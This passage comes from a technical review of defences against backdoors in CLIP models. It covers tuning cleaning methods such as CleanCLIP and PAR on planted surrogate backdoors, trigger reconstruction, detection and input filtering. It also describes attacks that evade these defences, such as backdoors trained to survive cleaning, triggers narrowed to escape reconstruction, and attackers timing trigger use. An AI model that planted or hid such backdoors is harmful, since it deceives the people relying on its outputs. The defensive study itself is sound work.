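For models whose original training used only the multimodal loss, Verma et al. suggest that the defender fine-tune for as long as resources allow and keep the last version. They base this on their runs on such a model, which all ended with high accuracy and low ASR.

The rule fails if training doesn't settle at such a point. Training didn't settle there for models trained with both losses, and the best version appeared partway through. A defender may be able to learn from the developer's documentation which loss was used. But knowing the loss isn't enough, because cleaning also considerably reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's model when its training and poisoning had both used only the multimodal loss.

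The defender also cannot use a plateau in accuracy to tell whether training has settled or the backdoor is gone. With a cosine schedule, accuracy levels off near the end of almost any run because the learning rate is close to zero and the weights have nearly stopped changing.

Longer training can also reduce accuracy. On the striped patch, doubling CleanCLIP's epochs lowered accuracy by another 3.3 points. Someone following this rule with more computing power would train longer and might lose more.

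### Practising on a planted backdoor

The remaining approach replaces the missing measurement with a similar one. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, called a surrogate backdoor, in a test model and finds out which settings remove it:

1. Take a test model that resembles the suspect one and fine-tune it on trusted pairs, some of which now carry a chosen trigger and a false caption.
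2. Clean copies of the test model with each candidate setting, using pairs without the trigger.
3. Measure clean accuracy and ASR for each copy, and keep the setting with the lowest ASR among those within the accuracy budget.
4. Clean the suspect model with that setting.

If $s$ is a setting and $\Delta$ is the budget, the choice is

$$s^*=\arg\min_s\ \text{ASR}_{\text{test}}(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{accuracy loss}_{\text{test}}(s)\le\Delta$$

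The defender can measure everything in this formula because they know the planted trigger. The last step is the uncertain one, because it works only if a setting that removes the planted backdoor also removes the hidden backdoor.

Tuning on a planted surrogate backdoor assumes that the chosen settings will also work on the hidden one. That assumption is safe when the two backdoors are alike, but then the defender must already know a good deal about the attack. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) makes this objection to competitions in which organisers provide poisoned models for tuning and then test on the same or similar attacks, which it says is arguably a "supervised defense". A convincing test of surrogate tuning therefore needs hidden triggers that differ from the planted one.

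Lukas and Kerschbaum came close to such a test on image classifiers. They planted a BadNet backdoor and searched for settings separately for each dataset, architecture and amount of trusted data, then used those settings against six different attacks. The defences included ordinary fine-tuning with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and their own method, Pivotal Tuning. Like PAR, Pivotal Tuning pushes a model's internal features away from those of a frozen copy, but it also penalises changes to the weights and requires labelled images.

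These are the ASRs for ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet. Adaptive Blend and Adaptive Patch give the attacker's label to only some of the marked training images, Adv uses a pattern computed on another model, and Refool imitates a reflection.

| Hidden trigger | Before cleaning | Pivotal Tuning, 1% of data | Pivotal Tuning, 2.5% of data | Weight decay, 2.5% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 97% | 20% | 4% | 23% |
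| Adaptive Blend | 56% | 44% | 5% | 3% |
| Adaptive Patch | 75% | 48% | 3% | 24% |
| Adv | 46% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Refool | 74% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| WaNet | 20% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

With 2.5% of the training data, or about 31,000 photos, Pivotal Tuning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of all six backdoors to 5% or below, which is good evidence that settings can transfer between different triggers. With 1% of the data, the two adaptive attacks kept more than twice the ASR of BadNet, so the BadNet result was a misleading guide to them. Weight decay on CIFAR-10 did worse still, leaving an ASR of 13% on BadNet and 64% on Adv with 1% of the data.

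Each figure comes from a single run. Lukas and Kerschbaum define effectiveness as the lowest ASR within the accuracy limit, and they measured ASR at regular intervals during cleaning. If the figures are the lowest points of each run, choosing when to stop still required the real trigger, and a defender without it would do somewhat worse.

### How well settings transfer on CLIP

Singh and colleagues' tuning is in effect a similar test on CLIP. The striped patch on ResNet-50 serves as the surrogate, and every other trigger serves as a hidden one.

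On ResNet-50, the striped patch turned out to be a cautious choice of practice trigger. CleanCLIP, RoCLIP and PAR all left a higher ASR on it than on any other trigger in the ImageNet tests. A defender who had practised on it would have expected an ASR of 42.4% from PAR and found 30.4% or less on the other seven triggers.

The same forecast would have been too optimistic for retrieval and for the larger ViT-L/14, because the hardest trigger on one encoder or task can be an easy one on another. On COCO retrieval, PAR left an ASR of 20.9% on the striped patch, but 24.1% on the triangles and 31.2% on BadCLIP. For CleanCLIP the gap was wider, with 52.1% on the striped patch and 76.0% on the striped overlay. On ViT-L/14, PAR removed the striped patch completely but left the text watermark with an ASR of 17.0%.

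The target class matters as well. When Singh and colleagues changed the target of the striped patch from "banana" to "refrigerator" or "strawberry", PAR's ASR fell from 42.4% to 34.4% and 28.8%, respectively. Halving the amount of poison lowered it to 19%, so a weakly planted surrogate will make the cleaning look better than it is. Lukas and Kerschbaum found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where repairing a BadNet backdoor lowered accuracy by nearly 2 points when it was planted with 2,000 images and by only about 1 point when it was planted with 10.

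Tests with a surrogate trigger can give a wrong estimate of how much of the backdoor will remain and still identify the right setting. PAR left a lower ASR than CleanCLIP, or tied with it at zero, in all 15 of Singh and colleagues' combinations of trigger and encoder. A defender who tested both methods on almost any of these triggers would have preferred PAR.

The ranking isn't always so stable, though. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ViT-B/32, which used different settings for PAR, CleanCLIP did better than PAR on BadNet (an ASR of 31% against 41%) and far worse on BadCLIP (77% against 20%). A defender who had tested on BadNet would have picked the wrong method for BadCLIP. A surrogate trigger can also mislead a defender about the weight of the self-supervised loss. ASR fell with every increase in the weight on the noise overlay, so a defender using that surrogate would choose a high weight,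 but a high weight didn't help against the striped patch.

### Practising on several backdoors

If one surrogate can mislead, the obvious remedy is to plant several and choose the setting whose worst result is best:

$$s^*=\arg\min_s\ \max_k\ \text{ASR}_k(s)$$

Here $k$ indexes the planted backdoors, and the accuracy budget must hold for each. The approach seems to be untested on CLIP, but published figures give a rough idea of its drawbacks. Suppose a defender with a ViT-B/32 model tests PAR on two planted backdoors, the triangle overlay and the striped patch, and accepts enough accuracy loss to allow thresholds up to 2.30. At the default threshold of 2.15, the ASR is 15.6% for the triangles and 50.1% for the stripes. Because the stripes are the worse case, the defender would choose 2.30, which lowers their ASR to 40.6%.

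If the trigger is the triangles, the higher threshold lowers accuracy by 1.1 points and ASR by only 3.5 points. To prepare for the striped patch with CleanCLIP on ResNet-50, a defender would have to raise the learning rate to 3e-5 and lose about 3 points of accuracy. If the model had a WaNet backdoor instead, the defender would probably lose about as much accuracy for no benefit, since the lower learning rate already removes that backdoor.

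Testing five settings on six planted backdoors requires six poisoning runs and 30 cleaning runs. If each run takes between a thousandth and a hundredth of the compute needed to train from scratch, as Singh and colleagues estimate for cleaning, the whole search takes about 4% to 36% of the compute needed for a new model. It is therefore important to keep the list of settings and triggers short.

The list should include different kinds of trigger. *Two Heads are Better than One* (2024), a study of text classifiers, faced the same problem when it built a validation set of suspected poisoned examples. It warns that a set covering only the triggers a defence already handles makes the defence look artificially good. For example, with CLIP, someone who tested CleanCLIP on BadNet, Blended and WaNet, using Singh and colleagues' settings, would have seen an ASR of at most 19.5% on ResNet-50, while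 the striped patch kept an ASR of 62.3%.

*Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019), a study of image classifiers, reconstructs possible triggers with a method that depends on a parameter related to the strength of the attack. When the right value is unknown, the method combines models built with several values. The combination wasn't always better than the best single model, but it avoided the failures caused by a badly chosen value. There seems to be no equivalent for the learning rate or loss weights in CLIP cleaning, where each setting produces a separate model and the defender has to deploy one of them.

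Choosing settings by testing on known triggers does not protect against an attacker who designs a backdoor to survive cleaning. Lukas and Kerschbaum built such a backdoor by training it into a small random subset of a classifier's weights. The backdoor still had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 75% after Pivotal Tuning with settings chosen on BadNet. The attack requires control over training, which an attacker has if they publish a poisoned checkpoint.

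### Choosing the test model

The defender also has to decide which model to plant the surrogate in. A clean model with the same architecture gives the clearest measurements, because it contains only the planted backdoor. But *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* points out that someone who has a clean model may not need a defence. If the suspect checkpoint is a copy of OpenAI's CLIP, the defender can use OpenAI's weights instead. A clean model is useful for testing mainly when the suspect model has been adapted to do something the original can't, such as recognising objects in satellite photos.

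Otherwise, the natural model to test settings on is a copy of the suspect one. *CSO-LLM* (2026) does this to tune a backdoor detector for language models. It fine-tunes some copies of the suspect model on clean data and plants a backdoor with the trigger "nb cf" in others. Then it picks the detector setting that finds the most planted backdoors while raising a false alarm on fewer than 10% of the models. If the suspect model was already poisoned, the planted backdoor is an additional one.

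The hidden backdoor can distort this kind of tuning because the copies treated as clean may still contain it. Fine-tuning on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor. If the backdoor remains, a detector setting that correctly finds it would appear to raise false alarms, and the search would reject that setting.

Tuning a cleaning method on such a copy avoids this problem, because the defender measures only the planted trigger. But the planted and hidden backdoors may not be equally hard to remove. Singh and colleagues' recipe exposes a model to about 10,000 poisoned images, while the models that Verma et al. poisoned may have been exposed to as many as 192,000. If the hidden backdoor is older and better learned, cleaning could remove the planted one and leave the hidden one largely intact.

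The surrogate and hidden backdoors could also affect each other. Planting the surrogate means training a copy of the suspect model on mostly clean pairs, which may weaken the hidden backdoor in the copy but not in the suspect model. If both backdoors have the same target, they point to the same captions, and cleaning might weaken or preserve them together. Singh and colleagues poisoned a cleaned model again, but PAR had already removed the first backdoor, so their experiment didn't test two backdoors at once. How two backdoors in one CLIP model respond to the same cleaning seems to be an open question.

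Fine-tuning the test model to plant the surrogate backdoor also lowers its accuracy before cleaning begins, so the drop measured during cleaning is smaller than the suspect model's will be. A defender should therefore expect a larger drop on the suspect model or measure it there directly, which doesn't require the trigger.

The poisoned pairs made for the surrogate must stay out of the real cleaning data. Five poisoned pairs among 100,000 were enough to spoil CleanCLIP when they carried the hidden trigger. Pairs with the surrogate trigger wouldn't reinforce the hidden backdoor, but they could teach the suspect model a new one.

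### An illustration with a five-point budget

The following example is built from published figures, and nobody has run it as an experiment. A defender has a ResNet-50 CLIP model with a clean accuracy of 57.6% and is willing to lose five points, so accuracy must stay at or above 52.6%. The model has a backdoor triggered by the striped patch, with an ASR of 99.8%, but the defender doesn't know this. The defender can choose either PAR with its default settings or one of the five CleanCLIP runs that Singh and colleagues measured on this model. For the surrogate, the defender plants an ordinary BadNet patch.

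| How the defender chooses | Resulting run | Accuracy lost | ASR on the hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies CleanCLIP's default learning rate | CleanCLIP, 5 epochs at 1e-5 | 2.1 points | 89.1% |
| Copies PAR's defaults | PAR, threshold 2.15 | 4.6 points | 42.4% |
| Spends the accuracy budget | CleanCLIP, 5 epochs at 2e-5, or PAR | 4.6 points | 62.3% or 42.4% |
| Trains CleanCLIP for as long as possible | CleanCLIP, 10 epochs at 2e-5 | 7.9 points | 33.0% |
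| Practises on a BadNet patch | PAR, threshold 2.15 | 4.6 points | 42.4% |

CleanCLIP and PAR both finish at exactly 53.0% accuracy, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger and chooses by accuracy budget has no reason to prefer the one with the lower ASR. The longest run has the lowest ASR in the table but exceeds the budget by almost three points. A budget of eight points wouldn't have led the defender to the best run either. Using as much of that budget as possible would mean choosing the 10-epoch run, which lost 7.9 points, over the five-epoch run at 3e-5, which lost 7.8 and had half the ASR.

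A defender who doesn't know the real trigger can break the tie between PAR and CleanCLIP by testing both on BadNet. On that trigger, PAR left an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.3% and CleanCLIP left 14.5%, so the defender would choose PAR. This is also the best option within the budget for someone who knows the real trigger. However, the defender would expect about 6% of attacks to succeed, when 42.4% succeed with the real trigger.

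A defender who mistakenly expects an ASR of 6.3% would see little reason to raise PAR's threshold, although a higher threshold can remove the striped patch from ResNet-50 completely. Had they planted a striped patch instead, they would have seen the 42.4% ASR and had good reason to raise the threshold.

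## Deciding whether to clean, and estimating the trigger first

Every rule for choosing settings applies only after the defender has decided to clean. Fine-tuning a model that has no backdoor lowers its accuracy with no benefit. Searching the model first for a pattern that works like a trigger can help the defender decide whether to clean, and perhaps allow a gentler repair.

### When cleaning is worth its cost

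Cleaning is worthwhile if the harm it should prevent is greater than the harm from extra mistakes on ordinary images:

$$p\times q\times\Delta_{\text{ASR}}\times H>\Delta_{\text{acc}}\times h$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model is poisoned, and $q$ is the share of inputs that would carry the trigger if it is. $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success rate (ASR) and $H$ is the harm from one hijacked input, meaning one for which the model gives the attacker's target. $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the accuracy lost and $h$ is the harm from one ordinary error. Rearranging puts the defender's guesses on the left and the experimental results on the right:

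$$p\,q\,\frac{H}{h}>\frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{ASR}}}$$

When Singh and colleagues used PAR on the ordinary BadNet patch, ResNet-50 lost 4.2 points of accuracy and 92.9 points of ASR, so the left side must exceed about 0.045. CleanCLIP on the striped patch gave up 4.6 points of accuracy for only 37.5 points of ASR, which raises the threshold to about 0.12. The table shows how many times worse a hijacked input must be than an ordinary error for cleaning to pay off:

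| Chance of poisoning | Share of inputs with the trigger | PAR on BadNet | CleanCLIP on the striped patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 4,500 | 12,300 |
| 10% | 1% | 45 | 123 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.9 | 2.5 |

A ratio in the thousands is plausible for a filter that keeps illegal images off a website, but not for an app that sorts holiday photos.

These thresholds are slightly too low because they use the accuracy that a poisoned model loses during cleaning. If poisoning is unlikely, the defender is probably cleaning an unpoisoned model. OpenAI's unpoisoned ResNet-50 lost 5.3 points after PAR, and using that loss raises the threshold for PAR on BadNet from 0.045 to about 0.057.

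The share of inputs with the trigger is the hardest quantity to estimate because the attacker controls it. Past traffic doesn't predict this share, since an attacker can wait for months and then put the trigger on every image they upload. They can also use the trigger only on the images that would do the most harm, which raises $H$. A safer estimate starts from the number of images an attacker could submit before anyone noticed.

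The calculation also assumes that harm adds up input by input, which isn't true when an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. The accuracy figures come from ImageNet and may differ on the defender's own task. The formula also compares only cleaning with doing nothing. If a trusted copy of the same model is available, switching to it is better than doing either.

### Searching for a trigger

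Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, looks for one pattern that sends many unrelated images to the same class. *CLIP-Inspector* uses a simple version. For each candidate class $c$, it searches for a faint pattern $\delta$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where $D$ is a set of unlabelled images and $l_c$ is the image's similarity to class $c$. The bracket is positive when class $c$ beats every other class. No pixel may change by more than 4/255, so the pattern stays almost invisible. The search should succeed much more easily for the attacker's target than for other classes, because the model has already learned a shortcut to it.

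The defender can add a reconstructed trigger to test images and measure an estimated ASR before and after each cleaning run, which provides the measurement that was missing for choosing settings. Tuning on a planted backdoor provides a similar measurement, but the reconstructed trigger exploits a weakness that the suspect model already had.

Estimating the trigger also allows a narrower repair. The defender can train the model to respond to images with the trigger as it does to the same images without it, while leaving most of the weights unchanged.

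CLIP makes the search harder because it has no fixed list of classes. The attacker's target can be any phrase, and a separate search for every phrase isn't feasible.

### How InverTune works

*InverTune*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, first identifies the attacker's likely target class so that the defender doesn't have to search every class. It begins with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, into any wrong class. In a backdoored model, these images tend to be misclassified as the attacker's target. The defender classifies a set of images with and without the perturbation, using the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and picks the class whose share of predictions rises most.

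For a BadCLIP backdoor with the target "mushroom", the share of images classified as mushrooms rose by 97.23 percentage points. The next class, "agaric" (a kind of mushroom), rose by only 2.13 points. The signal was much weaker for some other triggers. For WaNet, "mushroom" rose by 26.38 points and "agaric" by 25.99. For BadEncoder, "mushroom" rose the most, but by only 4.20 points.

The second step reconstructs a trigger for that target. The trigger consists of a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

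$$\tilde x=m\odot t+(1-m)\odot x$$

The search minimises a weighted sum of four losses. One moves the altered image towards the target's caption and away from other captions. The others limit the change in the image's embedding, the visible change in the picture, and the size of the mask. The reconstructed trigger needn't look like the real one as long as it has the same effect. On six backdoors, reconstructed triggers had ASRs between 75.58% and 90.81%, 4 to 9 points below those of the real triggers.

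The third step, activation tuning, changes only the part of the image encoder that responds most to the reconstructed trigger. It compares each layer's average activations with and without the trigger, and selects layers where the difference is more than one standard deviation above the mean. On ResNet-50, this leaves only the last of four stages. It then sorts the neurons there into two groups and updates only the more strongly affected group, using the loss

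$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{activation}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}$$

The first term makes the neurons respond alike to images with and without the reconstructed trigger. The second preserves the similarities between clean images and their captions. By default, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the repair takes 200 steps at a learning rate of 8e-6. The whole procedure takes about two hours on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

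### The reported 97.87% reduction

*InverTune*'s abstract reports an average ASR reduction of 97.87% and an accuracy loss of 3.07%. Both figures are percentage points, and both match a single experiment, BadCLIP on ResNet-50, where ASR fell from 98.36% to 0.49% and accuracy from 58.32% to 55.25%. The results for all six backdoors on ImageNet are as follows:

| Trigger | Before (accuracy / ASR) | After InverTune (accuracy / ASR) |
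|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 58.21% / 87.73% | 56.12% / 0.02% |
| Blended | 58.74% / 96.35% | 53.50% / 0.14% |
| SIG | 58.30% / 82.57% | 54.27% / 0.28% |
| WaNet | 58.64% / 96.18% | 54.76% / 0.09% |
| BadEncoder | 53.10% / 80.13% | 55.84% / 1.02% |
| BadCLIP | 58.32% / 98.36% | 55.25% / 0.49% |

Across the six models, ASR fell by 89.88 points on average and accuracy by about 2.6. The average accuracy loss is smaller than most of the individual losses because the BadEncoder model, which started with unusually low accuracy, gained 2.7 points, while the other five lost 3.7 on average. In COCO retrieval, average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

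The accuracy loss was also larger on other encoders. With BadCLIP, it was 6.1 points on ViT-B/32 and 7.0 on ViT-B/16, although ASR fell below 0.2% on both. InverTune seems to remove backdoors more completely than PAR or CleanCLIP, but its accuracy loss on Vision Transformers isn't clearly lower than theirs.

The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because InverTune used 50,000 ImageNet photos while the others used 500,000 pairs from CC3M. ImageNet photos resemble the test images, which also helped GARD. InverTune may benefit less from this resemblance, because its preservation loss keeps image-caption similarities at their old values instead of training the model to classify better.

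The weight $\beta$ produces a trade-off of its own. On the BadCLIP model, raising it gave these results:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.004% |
| 0.25 | 54.29% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 55.25% | 0.49% |
| 1.0 | 56.38% | 5.86% |
| 1.75 | 57.00% | 10.65% |

With $\beta=0$, the repair made the model unusable. The default of 0.5 is a sensible compromise, but the sweep measured ASR on the real trigger, and a defender would have to measure it on the reconstructed one.

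The four weights in the reconstruction step are easier to choose, because the defender can see how well each reconstructed trigger works on the suspect model. That check is needed because the search is more sensitive to the weights than the paper's phrase "low sensitivity" suggests. Raising the weight on mask size from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the reconstructed trigger's ASR from 76.38% to 12.44% on SIG and from 90.21% to 20.02% on Blended. Both triggers cover the whole image, so a penalty on large masks makes them harder to reconstruct.

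InverTune makes cleaning easier to justify because it loses less accuracy. On an unpoisoned ResNet-50, it lowered accuracy from 59.69% to 59.13% in one run and 59.02% in another, a loss of about 0.6 points compared with PAR's 5.3. When a BadNet backdoor is unlikely, this lowers the threshold for cleaning from about 0.057 to 0.007. The defender might not need the repair, since the triggers it reconstructed on that model had ASRs of only 0.06% and 0.17%. But two runs on one clean model are too few to establish how often the search would raise a false alarm.

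### Detecting a backdoor in the model

Detection methods are meant to answer that question by testing many models. *CLIP-Inspector* addresses the case where a company pays a provider to adapt CLIP by prompt tuning. The provider trains a small network that adjusts the class captions for each image and leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in the small network, where methods that examine the encoders won't find it.

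The method runs its search for 50 candidate classes, using 1,000 unlabelled images. It gives each class an anomaly score that combines how often the reconstructed pattern works with how low the search loss gets. If one class scores at least two standard deviations above the average, the method reports a backdoor with that class as the target.

The tests covered ten datasets, with one clean model and four backdoored models for each. The attacks were Blended, WaNet, a sparse and nearly invisible pattern called SIBA, and a prompt-tuning attack called BadCLIP, which is different from the patch attack of the same name. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. Its AUROC, the probability that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one, was 0.973, compared with 0.495 and 0.687 for two older methods. The false-alarm rate is very uncertain because only ten of the models were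 clean. Even a method that raised no false alarms on those ten could have a true rate above 20%.

CLIP-Inspector needs the model's weights and a list of classes that includes the target. Most of its tests are on a different kind of backdoor from the ones CleanCLIP and PAR try to remove. The *CLIP-Inspector* supplement reports a small test on backdoors in the image encoder itself, with overlays of noise, triangles and text. The method flagged all three, but its reconstructed trigger for the text overlay had an ASR of only 62.4%, against 94.7% for the real one.

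Text triggers require a different search because words can't change gradually as pixels can. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Assimilation Matters* that a trigger word in a backdoored text encoder makes the representations of all the words in a caption unusually similar. Their method, AMDET, inserts an artificial word vector into 4,000 captions and adjusts it to produce this effect. It also adjusts the vector to change each caption's meaning and to affect the suspect model differently from a trusted version. Without the comparison to a trusted model, AMDET detected no backdoors.

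They tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 benign models, with triggers of 1 to 15 tokens. These are the results when both the trigger and the target were text. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision if each group had 300 benign models:

| Model | Backdoors detected | False alarms on benign models |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.67% | about 13% |
| LongCLIP | 98.00% | about 13% |
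| SigLIP | 79.67% | 0% |

Results were similar when the target was an image. False alarms on CLIP may be more common than the table shows, since precision was only 75.65% in separate tests with the default thresholds. All the benign models had been fine-tuned on COCO captions, so models trained differently might give different results.

A pattern that overrides a model's normal behavior does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found backdoor-like vectors in OpenAI's official CLIP. Adding one to a prompt made an image generator produce almost the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt described. They consider this a natural weakness, and AMDET is designed to filter out such cases by checking how smoothly the loss changes around the vector.

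AMDET doesn't examine the image encoder, so it gives no information about image triggers such as BadNet or Blended. Its results on CLIP still show how much a detector can affect the decision to clean. If a model has a 10% chance of containing a text backdoor, an alarm raises that chance to about 43%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 1%. These figures assume that the attack resembles those in the tests. If an attacker uses a kind of trigger that the detector can't find, a clean result helps the attacker by making the defender less cautious.

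### What a failed search shows

A search that finds no trigger is evidence against the kinds of trigger and target it covered, if it was thorough enough to find them. For example, each of GARD's two searches worked on one type of trigger and barely affected the other.

A search can also fail because it had too little data or too few steps. The *CLIP-Inspector* supplement gives an example from a backdoored model trained to recognise human actions. The pattern reconstructed from 1,000 images sent 83.7% of test images to the attacker's target. The rate fell to 53.2% with 500 images and to 1% with 100, about what one would expect from a clean model. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 64 halved the number of steps and lowered the rate from 83.7% to 18.7%.

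The list of targets is another limitation. *InverTune* considers only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, arguing that most other targets will be close in meaning to one of them. As evidence, it reports that using "agaric" instead of "mushroom" still reduced ASR to 0.97%. That is encouraging for common objects but provides little evidence about a target such as a company name, which may have no close match in ImageNet.

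A method that looks for a single class that stands out can miss backdoors when a model has several, because they can mask one another. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), a study of image classifiers, leaves models with several poisoned classes to future work for this reason. InverTune handled two backdoors in one round. With four, the first round left three of them with ASRs of 21% to 23%. A second round brought all four below 3%, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points in total.

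An attacker can also make the trigger harder to find. In one test of CLIP-Inspector, the attacker trained models to respond to the exact trigger but not to slightly altered versions. The supplement reports detections in eight of the ten models. Another model had a high anomaly score but wasn't counted because the reconstructed pattern had an attack success rate (ASR) below 50%. The same rule should exclude one of the eight, which leaves seven. The narrower trigger was also less effective, with an average ASR of 64% on the classes used in training, compared with 99% for the original attack.

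Trigger estimation also misses very weak backdoors, though this is less serious. When only 0.01% of the training pairs were poisoned, InverTune couldn't identify the target, but the real trigger had an ASR of just 1.3%.

### When the reconstructed trigger is wrong

A repair based on the wrong trigger can leave the backdoor in place and still look successful. *InverTune* demonstrates this by repairing the same "mushroom" backdoor for different assumed targets:

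| Assumed target | Clean accuracy | ASR of the real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (correct) | 55.25% | 0.49% |
| Agaric | 55.70% | 0.97% |
| Maillot | 55.99% | 49.38% |
| Cardigan | 56.19% | 57.56% |
| Bee | 56.48% | 78.88% |

The models that kept more of their backdoor also had higher accuracy, so a defender who compared them by accuracy would choose the one that had kept most of its backdoor.

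The controls in the *CLIP-Inspector* supplement support the same conclusion. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images with the reconstructed trigger added lowered average ASR from 84.4% to 6.1%. ASR fell only to 47.0% with a pattern reconstructed for the wrong class and to 52.7% with random noise. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 81% in all three cases.

A pattern that makes the model predict the right target may not exploit the same weakness as the real trigger. When InverTune's third step used ordinary adversarial examples aimed at "mushroom" instead of the reconstructed trigger, the real BadCLIP trigger still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 33.42%.

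The same problem can mislead a defender who uses the reconstructed trigger only to choose settings. Suppose the real trigger is a striped patch, but the search finds a noise patch that works almost as well on the uncleaned model. In Singh and colleagues' tests, the ASR after CleanCLIP was about four times as high for the striped patch as for the noise patch, so the defender could badly underestimate the remaining risk. It seems to be an open question whether real and reconstructed triggers weaken at the same rate during CleanCLIP or PAR.

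The pattern's shape may help in choosing a repair. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) treats a compact mask as a sign of a patch and uses the recovered trigger for a targeted repair. It treats a diffuse mask as a sign of an image-wide trigger and recommends ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. The advice for diffuse masks looks unreliable for CLIP. In InverTune's tests, fine-tuning with the multimodal loss alone left ASRs of 64.10% on Blended, 58.38% on WaNet and 55.59% on SIG.

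A reconstructed trigger used for the repair isn't a fair test of it, because the model has trained on that trigger. Running a new search on the repaired model is a better check, though it can miss the same things as the first search. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes experiments in which backdoored image classifiers were trained to correctly classify images containing computed alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10, ASR stayed above 95% for three of the attacks. The paper attributes this to many patterns activating the same backdoor, so that suppressing one leaves others that work.

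### Filtering images and leaving the weights alone

A defender can also remove possible triggers from images before the model classifies them. This suits someone who can't fine-tune the model because they can only query it through an online service. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes one such method, CLIPGuard.

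CLIPGuard divides each image into a grid, masks one cell at a time and measures how far the image's embedding moves. Masking a small trigger should move the embedding unusually far. The method then uses SAM, a model that outlines objects, to find the exact regions within the most sensitive cells. It paints over each region with plausible background and measures how much the embedding and its similarity to the best-matching captions change. If the combined change exceeds a threshold, CLIPGuard keeps the painted-over version and passes it to the model.

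Filtering images instead of changing the weights still loses some accuracy, because the filter sometimes paints over something important in an ordinary image. Across four traditional attacks on a subset of ImageNet, filtering reduced average ASR from 98.07% to 4.18% and accuracy from 58.26% to 54.69%. On STL-10, a benchmark with ten classes, accuracy fell by 6.1 points. These losses are similar to those from fine-tuning, but the defender can limit them by filtering only images from untrusted sources, whereas a fine-tuned model makes its extra errors on images from every source.

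Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's ImageNet results need independent confirmation. They describe their model as ViT-B/16 and their test set as ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, on which 58% accuracy would be surprisingly low. Several of their figures for the undefended model, CleanCLIP and PAR are identical to those Singh and colleagues published for ResNet-50 on all 1,000 classes. For instance, their figures for a "physical" trigger match Singh and colleagues' figures for the striped patch. The table therefore doesn't provide a reliable comparison between filtering and fine-tuning.

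Filtering also takes time on every image. With an 8 × 8 grid, CLIPGuard takes 0.95 seconds per ImageNet photo, so a million photos would take about 11 days on one graphics card. A coarser 4 × 4 grid takes 0.54 seconds but raised the attack success rate from 3.14% to 10.87% in a test with misleading text as the trigger.

Masking separate regions seems best suited to patches. An overlay or warp covers the whole image, so most of it remains when the filter masks one cell. CLIPGuard's reported ASR of 5.92% on Blended is therefore somewhat surprising. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), which proposes another region-based filter, describes two further problems. Hiding part of an image can change the model's answer because that part contained the object. If several triggers work together, removing each one separately may change nothing, so the filter can miss them all.
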